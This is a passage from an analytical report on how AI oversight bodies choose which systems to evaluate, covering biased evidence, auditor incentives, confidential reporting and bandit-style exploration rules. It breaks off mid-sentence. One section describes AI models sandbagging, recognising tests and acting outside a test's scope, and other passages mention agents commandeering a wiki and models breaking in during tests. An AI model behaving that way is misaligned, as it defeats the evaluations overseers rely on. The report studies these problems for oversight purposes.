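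All these results come from models and simulations, so the size of such loops in practice is uncertain. Semsar and colleagues describe a field trial that compared days when an algorithm chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did. It found no significant racial differences in arrests, but it did not test the effects of long-term use. A loop in AI oversight would probably develop more slowly than one in policing, and would take longer to notice, because the body gets 20 results a year while a police force gets new data every day.

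### Missed violations, wasted evaluations and unfair burdens

Biased knowledge harms the public and the oversight body in different ways. The public is exposed to the violations that the body misses. In the running example, 24 offending systems stay in use if the new type is bad. The oversight body wastes evaluations. It finds nothing in 14 of the 20 it does each year, compared with 8 if it did them all on the new type.

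Evaluation also burdens companies, since it takes up their time even when it finds nothing. If two developers break the rules equally often but the regulator keeps evaluating the one it knows, that developer bears a burden that its competitor does not.

US tax audits show how large an uneven burden can be. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year. The Internal Revenue Service does not record race, so they used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. They tested the method on voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their race. Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The overall audit rate was 0.54%.

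Much of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Software that had no information about race picked most of these audits. Differences in how much tax people underreported could not explain the gap, because Black claimants had higher audit rates at every level of underreporting.

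To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what auditing other taxpayers would have revealed, which is the selective labels problem again. They addressed this by using nearly 72,000 audits of people the IRS had selected at random for research. With the claimants in this sample, they simulated rules that selected the same share of claimants for audit as the IRS did but were designed for different objectives.

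| How the IRS chooses which claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

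Changing what the audits look for reverses the direction of the racial gap. The main IRS programme for these audits looks for overclaimed credits, which often involve a child who does not meet the rules, and Black claimants made that error more often. But the people who owed the most had hidden business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap further. For example, the birth certificates the IRS uses to check claims more often lacked information about the father when the taxpayer was Black.

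This resulted mainly from what the IRS had decided to look for, not from a runaway feedback loop. The choice also kept audit costs down, since auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Targeting all underreporting would have made these audits almost ten times as expensive, but in the simulation it raised the amount found per audit from $5,952 to $10,164, an increase far larger than the extra cost.

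AI oversight could repeat this mistake, although the racial figures do not carry over because its targets are companies and their systems. A regulator that trained a model to predict violations of any kind would learn mostly about the kinds that are easy to find, such as missing documents. Small developers without compliance staff may well have more of these violations. The regulator would then send evaluators to small companies, while a dangerous flaw that takes a dozen specialists to detect went unexamined at a large one.

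### Wrong estimates and errors that persist

Lawmakers who set an oversight body's budget and powers will want to know how common violations are. The body in the running example could report from its records that 30% of the systems it evaluated broke the rules, or that it finds 6 violations a year among 200 systems, which is 3%. The true prevalence is 21% if the new type is bad and 10% if it is not, so the first figure is too high and the second too low either way.

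More data of the same kind would not help. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) contains an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true average of 0.5, and a score predicts each outcome perfectly. If auditors examine every case that scores above 0.5 and, say, a tenth of the rest, the average of the cases they examine will be about 0.70. Examining more cases in the same way would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions can also fail, because, as Chugg, Henderson and colleagues point out in *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation*, bias in how an agency collected its data also biases the model. They add that the law often requires precise estimates of this kind.

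Some of these errors can last indefinitely, because evaluations correct overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. If the regulator overestimates the risk in a group, it evaluates that group, finds fewer violations than it expected and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates the risk, it doesn't evaluate the group, so it gets no evidence that would correct the error.

A clean record can make the second error worse. A company may have one because it complies, because an audit missed a violation, or because its inspector rarely audits anyone. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models these possibilities and shows that detection removes violators faster where inspectors have the capacity to audit, so the remaining violators are increasingly those whose inspectors rarely do.

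A rule can also hide evidence of whether it is still needed. In *Regulatory Fog*, Warren and Wilkening (2010) model a factory that may be in a good state, in which it has no reason to pollute, or a bad one, in which it will pollute unless regulated. The state changes from time to time. Pollution costs society 1 in each period, and regulation costs *d*, which is less than 1. A regulated factory is clean in either state, so the regulator can't tell which state it is in without lifting the regulation and risking pollution.

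Suppose the state has a 5% chance of changing in each period, in either direction. Just after seeing pollution, the regulator believes there is a 95% chance that the next period will be bad. As it continues to regulate, this figure falls towards 50% but never below it. A regulator that could always observe the state would regulate permanently only if *d* were 0.05 or less. The limit rises to about 0.16, by Warren and Wilkening's formula, for a regulator that can't always observe the state and values each period 10% less than the one before. If *d* is between these two limits, this second regulator will never lift the regulation, even if it acts purely in the public interest and the regulation is unnecessary half the time.

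Small experiments with deregulation are of limited help because they cost money, their results are imprecise, and companies that know an experiment is temporary may behave differently than they would under a permanent change. In the journal version of the paper (2012), Warren and Wilkening conclude that such experiments do not eliminate the problem.

Warren and Wilkening's regulator learns only when it stops regulating. An AI oversight body learns only when it evaluates, but it can also face their regulator's problem. If developers must stop their models from answering questions about dangerous pathogens, and no attack occurs, the rule may be preventing attacks or it may be unnecessary. Unlike that regulator, AI evaluators with enough access can test a copy of the model without its safeguards in a closed environment. This would show what the model can do, though not how many people would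 try to misuse it.

### When outside evidence is enough

A body that can run few evaluations might reasonably argue that it doesn't need to explore on purpose, because its cases will vary anyway, other people will report what it misses, and the worst errors will come to light. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as reinforce it. In the running example, if the violation rate among flagged systems fell below 16%, the body would switch to the new type simply to find more violations.

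Outside evidence did correct a regulator in the case of American airlines. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes between states, but flights within Texas and within California were outside its authority, so researchers could eventually use them to see what happened without it. They found that a ticket between San Francisco and Los Angeles cost less than half as much as one between Boston and Washington, a similar distance, with no noticeable increase in risk or delay. Warren and Wilkening credit this evidence with a major part in the deregulation of 1978. The evidence was persuasive because the unregulated routes resembled the regulated ones and anyone could check the fares, but deregulation still came some forty years after the board took control.

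Differences among the people who choose cases can help in a similar way. Some judges release more defendants than others, so the lenient judges' cases show what happens to people a strict judge would have detained. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare algorithms with judges. D'Amour explains that results from two decision-makers with different habits can narrow uncertainty more than results from either alone, but the outcomes of cases that neither would choose remain unknown. AI oversight bodies in different countries could benefit from pooling their results if they chose their targets differently, but pooling would add little if they all evaluated the same few prominent models.

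How well outside reports correct the distortion depends on who can see the violations. Ensign and colleagues added residents' reports to their urn, gave them the same weight as the officer's discoveries, and assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. By their formula, these accurate reports would remove most of the distortion for two areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%. The areas would receive about 46% and 54% of the visits, close to the correct 48% and 52%.

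The same formula gives a very different answer when reports are uneven. Suppose the two areas are the flagged group, with a violation rate of 30% and accurate reports, and a new type, with a rate of 60% and no reports. All the visits end up going to the flagged group, although violations are twice as common in the new type. A study of Bogotá summarised by Semsar and colleagues found a similar effect. Its simulations used crimes reported by victims, and the models predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the actual crime rate.

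An oversight body can rely on outside reports for harms that users recognise, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. It cannot rely on them for weak security around a model's weights, or for a dangerous capability that nobody has yet used, because no one outside the company can report these. Even when outsiders can see a violation, they may have their own reasons for reporting it or keeping quiet.

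## Evidence supplied by companies, complainants and paid auditors

An oversight body that does 20 evaluations a year depends on others for most of what it knows about the remaining 180 systems. Companies report on themselves, auditors report on the companies that pay them, and users complain. Even during an evaluation, the company often decides which model and documents the evaluators see. Relying on this evidence adds errors to those from the body's own choice of targets. Choosing targets at random would not remove the errors in the evidence, because a company chosen at random can still decide what to show.

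### What developers disclose

A company's report can be wrong even if nobody meant to mislead. Anthropic's July disclosure of three break-ins by its models relied on a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts. Staff came across these in August because they were assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in among them. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

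Companies also choose when to disclose. In early September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on tasks. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months.

A company's evidence may also fail to support its conclusion, even when the conclusion is right. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing response as a negative answer. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

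Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed and has shown METR fuller versions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed for METR whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a reasonable motive for leaving out specific weaknesses, since a published description could end up in the training data of later models, but the omission gave other readers too favourable a picture.

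The same thing happened with Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version of the *Risk Report* (2026) said that the speed-up was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

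Both omissions favoured the company, though two cases from one developer don't establish a pattern. The omissions came to light because Anthropic let outsiders read the private version. A regulator that compared developers' risk by the problems they disclosed would rank the most open developer as the riskiest and give a clean record to one that disclosed nothing.

Evaluators also need to know which version of a model they are testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. This suits an evaluator who wants to learn what a model can do, but an enforcer checking whether a product complies needs the version on sale, with its safeguards.

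Neither version provides information about a more capable model that the company uses internally but has not released. METR has made some progress on this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. In its later work on Anthropic's research speed, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. Brinsa writes that METR did not ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

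In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge the investigators as well as the company, and it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

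### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An understaffed oversight body can leave much of the work to private auditors, as Stein and colleagues recommend for the simpler checks. But if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose a customer by reporting violations.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how much this matters in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also studied inspections. Some industrial plants there had to submit an environmental audit every year, and the plants hired the auditors themselves. The two-year experiment covered 473 of these plants. About half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers later repeated a random fifth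 of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing numbers rather than measuring badly. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Because the new rules were introduced together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

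Reports as unreliable as the old ones would badly mislead the body in the running example. Suppose the new type is bad, with 24 of its 40 systems in violation, and private auditors examine all 40. If they are as lenient as Gujarat's auditors were, they will report about three violations, a rate of 7%. The body had thought there was a one-in-five chance that the new type was bad. It would now feel sure that the type was about as safe as ordinary systems, and so would be worse off than with no audits.

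Gujarat's remedy would take more work to apply to AI. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again with a standard instrument, but repeating an AI audit might take a specialist team weeks. If private auditors examined all 200 systems in the example, rechecking a fifth of them would take 40 evaluations, twice as many as the body can do in a year. Random assignment is also harder when very few auditors are qualified. Paying auditors from a central fund looks easier to copy.

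Bova and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model in *Both eyes open* to ask how a government should pay AI auditors if it can't tell good audits from bad ones. In the model, doing good audits costs an auditor 1 unit more than doing bad ones. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a bad one never does. Companies can see which kind of auditor they face before they decide whether to develop AI safely, and in the cases of most interest, they do so only if the auditor is good.

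A flat payment to every auditor gives them no reason to do good audits, because bad auditors receive it too. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails. A company that faces a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and is left with the extra cost of a good audit. Auditors then learn to do bad audits, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back if the government later finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Suppose the payment is 1.2 and a good audit costs the auditor 1 more than a bad one. A good auditor deters violations, keeps the payment and nets 0.2, while a bad auditor misses violations, loses the payment and nets 0. Good audits are therefore more profitable as long as the payment is larger than their extra cost.

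Even then, some auditors in the model continue to do bad audits. If companies are unsafe whoever audits them, a good auditor misses too many violations to cover its costs. The benefit is also smaller with about 10 AI companies than with 50, and advanced AI has only a few large developers. The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the government will find out about missed violations. It will learn of some when they cause harm. To find the others, the body would need something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, even if it could make them for only one audit in twenty.

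### Complaints and familiar inspectors

Complainants usually have no reason to protect the company, and the body does not have to pay them, but they may be prejudiced. Ho and Altenburger's *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* shows that a much-publicised idea, using consumer data such as online reviews to decide which restaurants to inspect, can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. If customers are quicker to blame an Asian restaurant for an upset stomach, for example, a model trained on their reviews will send inspectors there more often than its hygiene justifies.

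Leaving ethnicity out of the model may not solve this, because other features can stand in for it. Ho and Altenburger studied a correction that includes ethnicity when fitting the model, so that the other features do not absorb its influence, and then averages it out when making predictions. They found that it may fail when the groups differ greatly in their other features. If nearly all reviews that mention dumplings are about Asian restaurants, the model has too little data to learn what the word predicts about other restaurants, so it has to extrapolate. Common machine-learning methods make the problem worse.

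The reviews may not have been worth using. In *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, Altenburger and Ho also re-examined influential research from Seattle that had found reviews useful for predicting poor hygiene. That research had used only 612 of about 13,000 inspections, those with very good or very bad scores. When they used all the inspections, reviews did not significantly improve on predictions from a restaurant's past results.

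Complaints about AI would probably be biased in other ways. Popular products attract more complaints than obscure ones with the same faults, and a competitor could file a complaint just to tie up a rival's staff. An oversight body could correct for popularity by comparing complaints per user, if companies disclosed how many users they have.

Inspectors' findings also depend on how well they know a place. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied 426,831 unannounced inspections of Florida restaurants between 2004 and 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant found 9.36 violations on average, 27% more than returning inspectors. The number jumped whenever a new inspector took over and fell sharply on that inspector's second visit.

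Jin and Lee think corruption is an unlikely explanation, because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine and the inspector did not set the amount. A restaurant willing to pay a bribe would also have had reason to do so on the first visit. The state was also not sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. Two explanations remained: restaurants learned what their inspector cared about and fixed those things, and inspectors looked less thoroughly once they thought they knew where the problems were. After allowing for differences between inspectors, Jin and Lee found that a new inspector still reported 13–18% more violations than the previous one had on a second visit. They attribute this mainly to the new inspector looking more closely.

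Evaluators who return to an AI developer already know its systems and can start work sooner. But the developer also gets to know their tests, and can train a model to do well on that kind of test. A fall in violations between a first and second evaluation by the same team is therefore weak evidence that the developer has improved. Changing one or two members of the team each time might keep most of its knowledge while bringing in a newcomer who checks everything.

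### Behaviour that changes under observation

Accurate measurements can also mislead if the people being measured know when to expect them. Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only one day in six, on a schedule that the government publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on other days. The gap was wider when an area was in danger of breaching federal limits, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, so local governments may have helped to cause it. The effect is small, but extra readings taken on the same schedule would have the same bias.

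An AI model can behave differently during a test even if nobody at the company arranged it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes during them. An AI model might follow the rules in tests and break them in ordinary use. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Like the cars, the model could do either without being conscious.

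Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the stakes with a simple calculation. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. If a misaligned model misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks, its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A model that passes every test then has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

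But if a misaligned model can tell tests from ordinary use and misbehaves only in ordinary use, it will pass every test, just as a well-behaved model does. However many tests the model passes, the evaluator should still think there is a 50% chance that it is misaligned. Making tests indistinguishable from real use restores much of their value, because a model that can't tell the difference has to misbehave as often in tests as afterwards, and a high rate would get it caught. If the evaluators detect every lapse in the 1,000 tests and reject any model that has one, no fixed rate of misbehaviour produces more than about four lapses on average over 10,000 later uses.

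Models sometimes recognise tests. Kovařík and colleagues describe a model that considered, in its written reasoning, giving wrong answers because a high score in biology would have prevented its release, and then decided against it. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. In the UK institute's test of Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being tested. Until someone settles the matter, a regulator shouldn't treat the improvement as a fall in risk.

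Zou could detect the gap because satellites kept measuring when the monitors did not. The nearest equivalent for AI is the developer's record of what its models do in ordinary use.

### Whether to separate learning from punishment

If companies hide information because they fear punishment, one remedy is to assign learning to a body that cannot punish them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that the British and American AI safety institutes rely on companies' cooperation. A company that loses trust in an institute might withhold anything the law does not require it to share.

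The best evidence for separating learning from enforcement comes from American aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded in 1975 with a reporting scheme that offered limited immunity. The FAA soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, so the space agency NASA has received the reports since 1976.

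NASA removes names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. The FAA does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an accidental violation that they report within ten days, although it can still use evidence from other sources to establish that a violation took place. These protections do not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often something happens, because people choose whether to report.

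AI developers differ from pilots in ways that weaken the argument. Immunity removes the fear of losing a licence, which is mostly what a pilot fears, but an AI developer also fears competitors, lawsuits and bad publicity. Anthropic redacted much of its evidence for commercial reasons, even though METR cannot punish anyone. Removing names also works less well when there are only a few developers, since a description of an incident might identify the company. Confidential reporting seems better suited to developers' employees. Like pilots, they are numerous and see mistakes that their employer may not pass on, though they would need protection from their employer more than from the regulator.

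A body that cannot punish can still have the power to compel access. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, cannot fine an airline or write safety rules, but it can issue subpoenas. American law also prevents people who sue for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence. Thurnherr points out that an institute may lack the authority to demand information, or may not know what to ask for. Lawmakers could provide the authority by giving an AI investigator the same combination of powers as the board.

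Making sure that somebody acts on the findings is harder. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board urged the FAA to require fire detection and suppression systems in such holds, but the FAA decided that the cost was not justified. In 1996 a fire in a hold of the same type brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed 110 people, and the board named the FAA's failure to require these systems among the causes. The FAA made them compulsory in 1998. A regulator that had investigated the first fire itself might also have judged the systems too expensive, but it could have required them without persuading another agency.

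For AI, separation would also make two bodies compete for the same few evaluators. Both might have to examine the same system, even though a single evaluation can serve both learning and enforcement. No study seems to have compared what AI companies disclose to the UK institute, which cannot fine them, with what they disclose to the AI Office, which can. Without such evidence, the case for two complete bodies looks weak.

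Keeping confidential reports separate from enforcement would take far fewer resources than having separate evaluators for learning and enforcement. A small independent office could receive the reports from developers and their staff and pass on the technical lessons, while one group of evaluators served both purposes. The regulator could still punish a company, but only with evidence it had gathered itself. The office would need an exception for immediate danger, and it should follow aviation in refusing to protect deliberate violations. Otherwise a company could escape punishment for anything it did by reporting it.

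## What an evaluation is worth for the information it gives

A group of evaluators that serves both purposes still has to divide its time between them. If the body in the running example is willing to quantify its uncertainty, it can calculate whether a few evaluations of the new type would be worth the violations it would miss among the flagged systems.

### The value of information

An evaluation is worth the violations it finds now, plus the additional violations that later evaluations find because of what it taught. Decision theorists call the second part the value of information. To calculate it, the body works out which group it would choose after each possible result, averages over those results, and subtracts what it would find if it had to choose without them:

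value of information = *N* × (E[max *r* after the result] − max *r* before the result)

Here *r* is a group's expected violation rate, max takes the highest rate among the groups, E is the average over the possible results, and *N* is the number of later evaluations that can use what was learned.

The value is never negative, because the body can always ignore a result, but it is zero if no result would change a choice. For example, the body already knows that 5% of ordinary systems are in violation, so no result from evaluating one more of them would change its plans.

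A single evaluation can have no value as information even when several together would have some. Suppose the body thought there was only a 5% chance that the new type was bad. If it evaluated one such system and found a violation, that chance would rise to 39% and the expected violation rate to 26%. The body would still choose the flagged systems, whose expected rate is 30%. Two violations in two evaluations would change that choice, but a body that judged each evaluation separately would never run the first one.

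### The running example in full

In the original example, the body thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the new type is bad. Suppose that for one year it moves four of its 20 evaluations from the flagged systems to the new type. On average, it finds 0.30 violations per evaluation among flagged systems and 0.16 in the new type, so it would find 4 × (0.30 − 0.16) = 0.56 fewer violations on average that year.

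At the end of the year, the body updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the result if that possibility is true, then rescales the products to sum to one. For example, if two of the four systems are in violation, that result had a 34.6% chance if the type is bad and a 1.35% chance if it is not. The products are 0.2 × 0.346 = 0.069 and 0.8 × 0.0135 = 0.011, so the probability that the type is bad rises to 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.011), or about 86%.

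| Violations among the four | Chance of this result | Probability that the type is bad | Expected violation rate | Best group next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 0.8% | 5.4% | Flagged |
| 1 | 16.8% | 18.3% | 15.1% | Flagged |
| 2 | 8.0% | 86.5% | 52.5% | New type |
| 3 or 4 | 9.5% | 99.6% | 59.8% | New type |

The body should therefore move all 20 evaluations to the new type if it finds two or more violations. If the type is bad, there is an 82% chance of this, and the body then finds 12 violations a year instead of 6. If the type is not bad, there is a 1.4% chance that the body will switch by mistake and find 1 violation a year instead of 6. The expected gain in each later year is

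0.2 × 0.82 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.014 × 5 = 0.93 violations.

The body recovers its 0.56 violations about seven months into the following year. If it could learn for certain whether the type was bad, it would gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 violations a year, and four evaluations provide more than three-quarters of that. The first few evaluations add the most. With one evaluation, the body would give up 0.14 violations and gain 0.52 a year, while with eight it would give up 1.12 and gain 1.12 a year. If it went from four to eight, it would take about three years to recover the additional violations given up.

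### When learning pays

The result depends heavily on how likely the body thinks it is that the new type is bad. If the chance is one in 20 instead of one in five, moving four evaluations means finding 0.89 fewer violations, and the expected gain falls to 0.18 violations a year, so making up the loss takes about five years. This estimate is a little pessimistic, because a body that switched by mistake would find only about one violation in its next 20 evaluations and would switch back. Allowing for that, it takes just under four years. The chance has to be at least 15% for the gain to make up the loss within one year. Above 45%, the body should switch to the new type without testing it first, because that type already has the higher expected violation rate.

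How long the lesson remains useful also matters. If developers withdrew the new type after six months, the body would not recover its costs even with a one-in-five chance.

The gain also depends on how many systems the result applies to. If there were only five systems of the new type, switching could improve only five evaluations a year. The gain would fall to 0.23 violations, and making up the initial loss would take more than two years. An oversight body should therefore prefer to explore where one result is informative about many systems. For example, evaluating a safeguard that a dozen developers have copied from each other provides more useful information than an equally uncertain evaluation of a unique product.

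The case for using evaluations to learn is that the loss happens once and the benefit recurs. In the example, the body misses less than a tenth of the violations it would otherwise find in one year, in exchange for a fair chance of doubling the number it finds in every later year. The main objection is that the loss is certain, while the benefit depends on a guess about the new type. But a body that never evaluates the new type is guessing too, because it assumes that the chance of a high violation rate is too small to matter.

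A better objection is that some bodies could not act on what they learned. New York's buildings department, for instance, could have used little of what it learned from random inspections unless it was also willing to send inspectors where nobody had complained. An AI oversight body should decide in advance which results would lead it to reassign its evaluators.

### Standard rules for repeated choices

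The calculation above covers one experiment followed by one decision. Bandit algorithms make such choices repeatedly, using each result to guide the next choice. Researchers usually judge them by regret, which here is the number of violations the body would have found by always evaluating the group with the highest true rate, minus the number it found. If the new type is bad, a body that stays with the flagged systems adds 6 to its regret every year.

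That body follows a myopic policy, one that uses all past data but ignores what it would learn from the next evaluation. The simplest remedy, called epsilon-greedy, is to pick a group at random with probability ε and otherwise pick the group that looks best. If ε is 0.2, about four of the 20 evaluations go to random groups and only one or two of those are of the new type, so collecting four results there takes about three years.

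The waste also never ends. If the new type turns out to be no worse than ordinary systems, the body still catches about 0.67 fewer violations a year because of the random share, however sure it has become that the new type is no worse. *Online Learning* (2018) explains that a constant ε makes regret grow in proportion to time.

Reducing ε over time solves this in principle. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), regret grows only logarithmically if ε at the *t*-th choice is *K*/(*d*²*t*), where *K* is the number of options and *d* is a number smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. But the rule performs badly if *d* is far from the true gap, which the body doesn't know. Even with a good guess, the rule suits a small body poorly. With three groups and *d* close to 0.25, the body would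 choose its first 48 evaluations, more than two years' work, entirely at random.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules direct exploration to where the body knows least. The body scores each group by an optimistic estimate of its violation rate and evaluates the group with the highest score. In the textbook version, the score is

estimated rate + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where *t* is the number of evaluations so far and *n* is the number in that group. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as results accumulate. A group may score highly because it has many violations or because the body has hardly looked at it.

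The textbook bonus is very large. Suppose the body gives the flagged group no bonus because it knows the rate there, and every system of the new type that it evaluates complies. The new type's score would fall below the flagged group's 0.30 only after about 100 clean results, which would take five years. A more practical version uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval as the score. After *n* clean results, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 53% after four, 31% after eight and 28% after nine, so the body would return to the flagged systems after nine.

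Under Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, the body randomly draws a violation rate for each group before each evaluation. It draws each rate with the probability it assigns to that rate, then evaluates the group with the highest draw. In the example, the draw for the new type is 60% one time in five and 5% otherwise, so the new type gets four of the 20 evaluations on average. If two of those four evaluations reveal violations, the new type gets about 17 of the next 20, and if none do, it gets roughly one evaluation every six years.

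*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) compares epsilon-greedy with a variant of Thompson sampling that explores more than the standard version, in a simulated search for the best of six options. With the settings the paper shows in detail, epsilon-greedy needed about 13,000 trials on average and the variant about 4,700. Epsilon-greedy used nearly as many trials on the worst option as on the second best.

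Under certain conditions there is an exact solution, the Gittins index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea with two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. The first contains a prize of 14 with probability 1/2, and the second a prize of 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise they are empty. The player can open both but keep only one prize. A box's index is the guaranteed prize at which the player would gain nothing on average by opening the box. For the first box, this is the *g* that solves ½ × (14 − *g*) = 1, which is 12. For the second, ⅕ × (18 − *g*) = 1 gives 13. The player should therefore open the second box first, although its average prize is only 3.6, compared with 7 for the first. If the player already has a sure prize of 10, this order is worth 11.4 on average, and the reverse order 11.3.

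A group's index is the known violation rate that an oversight body would find just as attractive as evaluating the group with the option to stop later. The flagged group's rate is known, so its index is 0.30. Suppose the body learns each result before it chooses the next target and values each year's detections 10% less than the previous year's. The new type's index is then about 0.58 if there is one chance in five that the type is bad, and about 0.50 even if there is only one chance in 20. The index is so high because a bad type would let the body find violations in 60% of its evaluations for years, and the body can stop after a few clean results. Starting from one chance in five, a body following this rule would evaluate systems of the new type one at a time and return to the flagged group if the first four all complied.

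The conditions are strict, since the options have to be independent and only the chosen one may change. Systems in different groups may come from the same developer, so a result in one group is often evidence about another, which breaks independence. Grant, Leslie and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Policies for Perimeter Surveillance Problems*, point out that the theory also fails in problems like theirs, where a controller assigns several searchers at once. An oversight body with three teams faces much the same problem. Scully and Terenin show that index rules often perform well where they are not optimal, but an oversight body would have to check whether they do in its own case.

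### An exploration bonus tested on hiring records

Most evidence about these rules comes from theory and simulation, but *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested an exploration bonus for choosing whom to interview, using a large American company's job applicant records. The company interviewed only about 5% of applicants, so it faced the same selective labels problem as an oversight body.

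They compared two algorithms, both trained on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then applied to almost 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. The myopic algorithm picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed. The other used a UCB rule, which added a bonus for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics were unusual in the data so far. In simplified form, the score was

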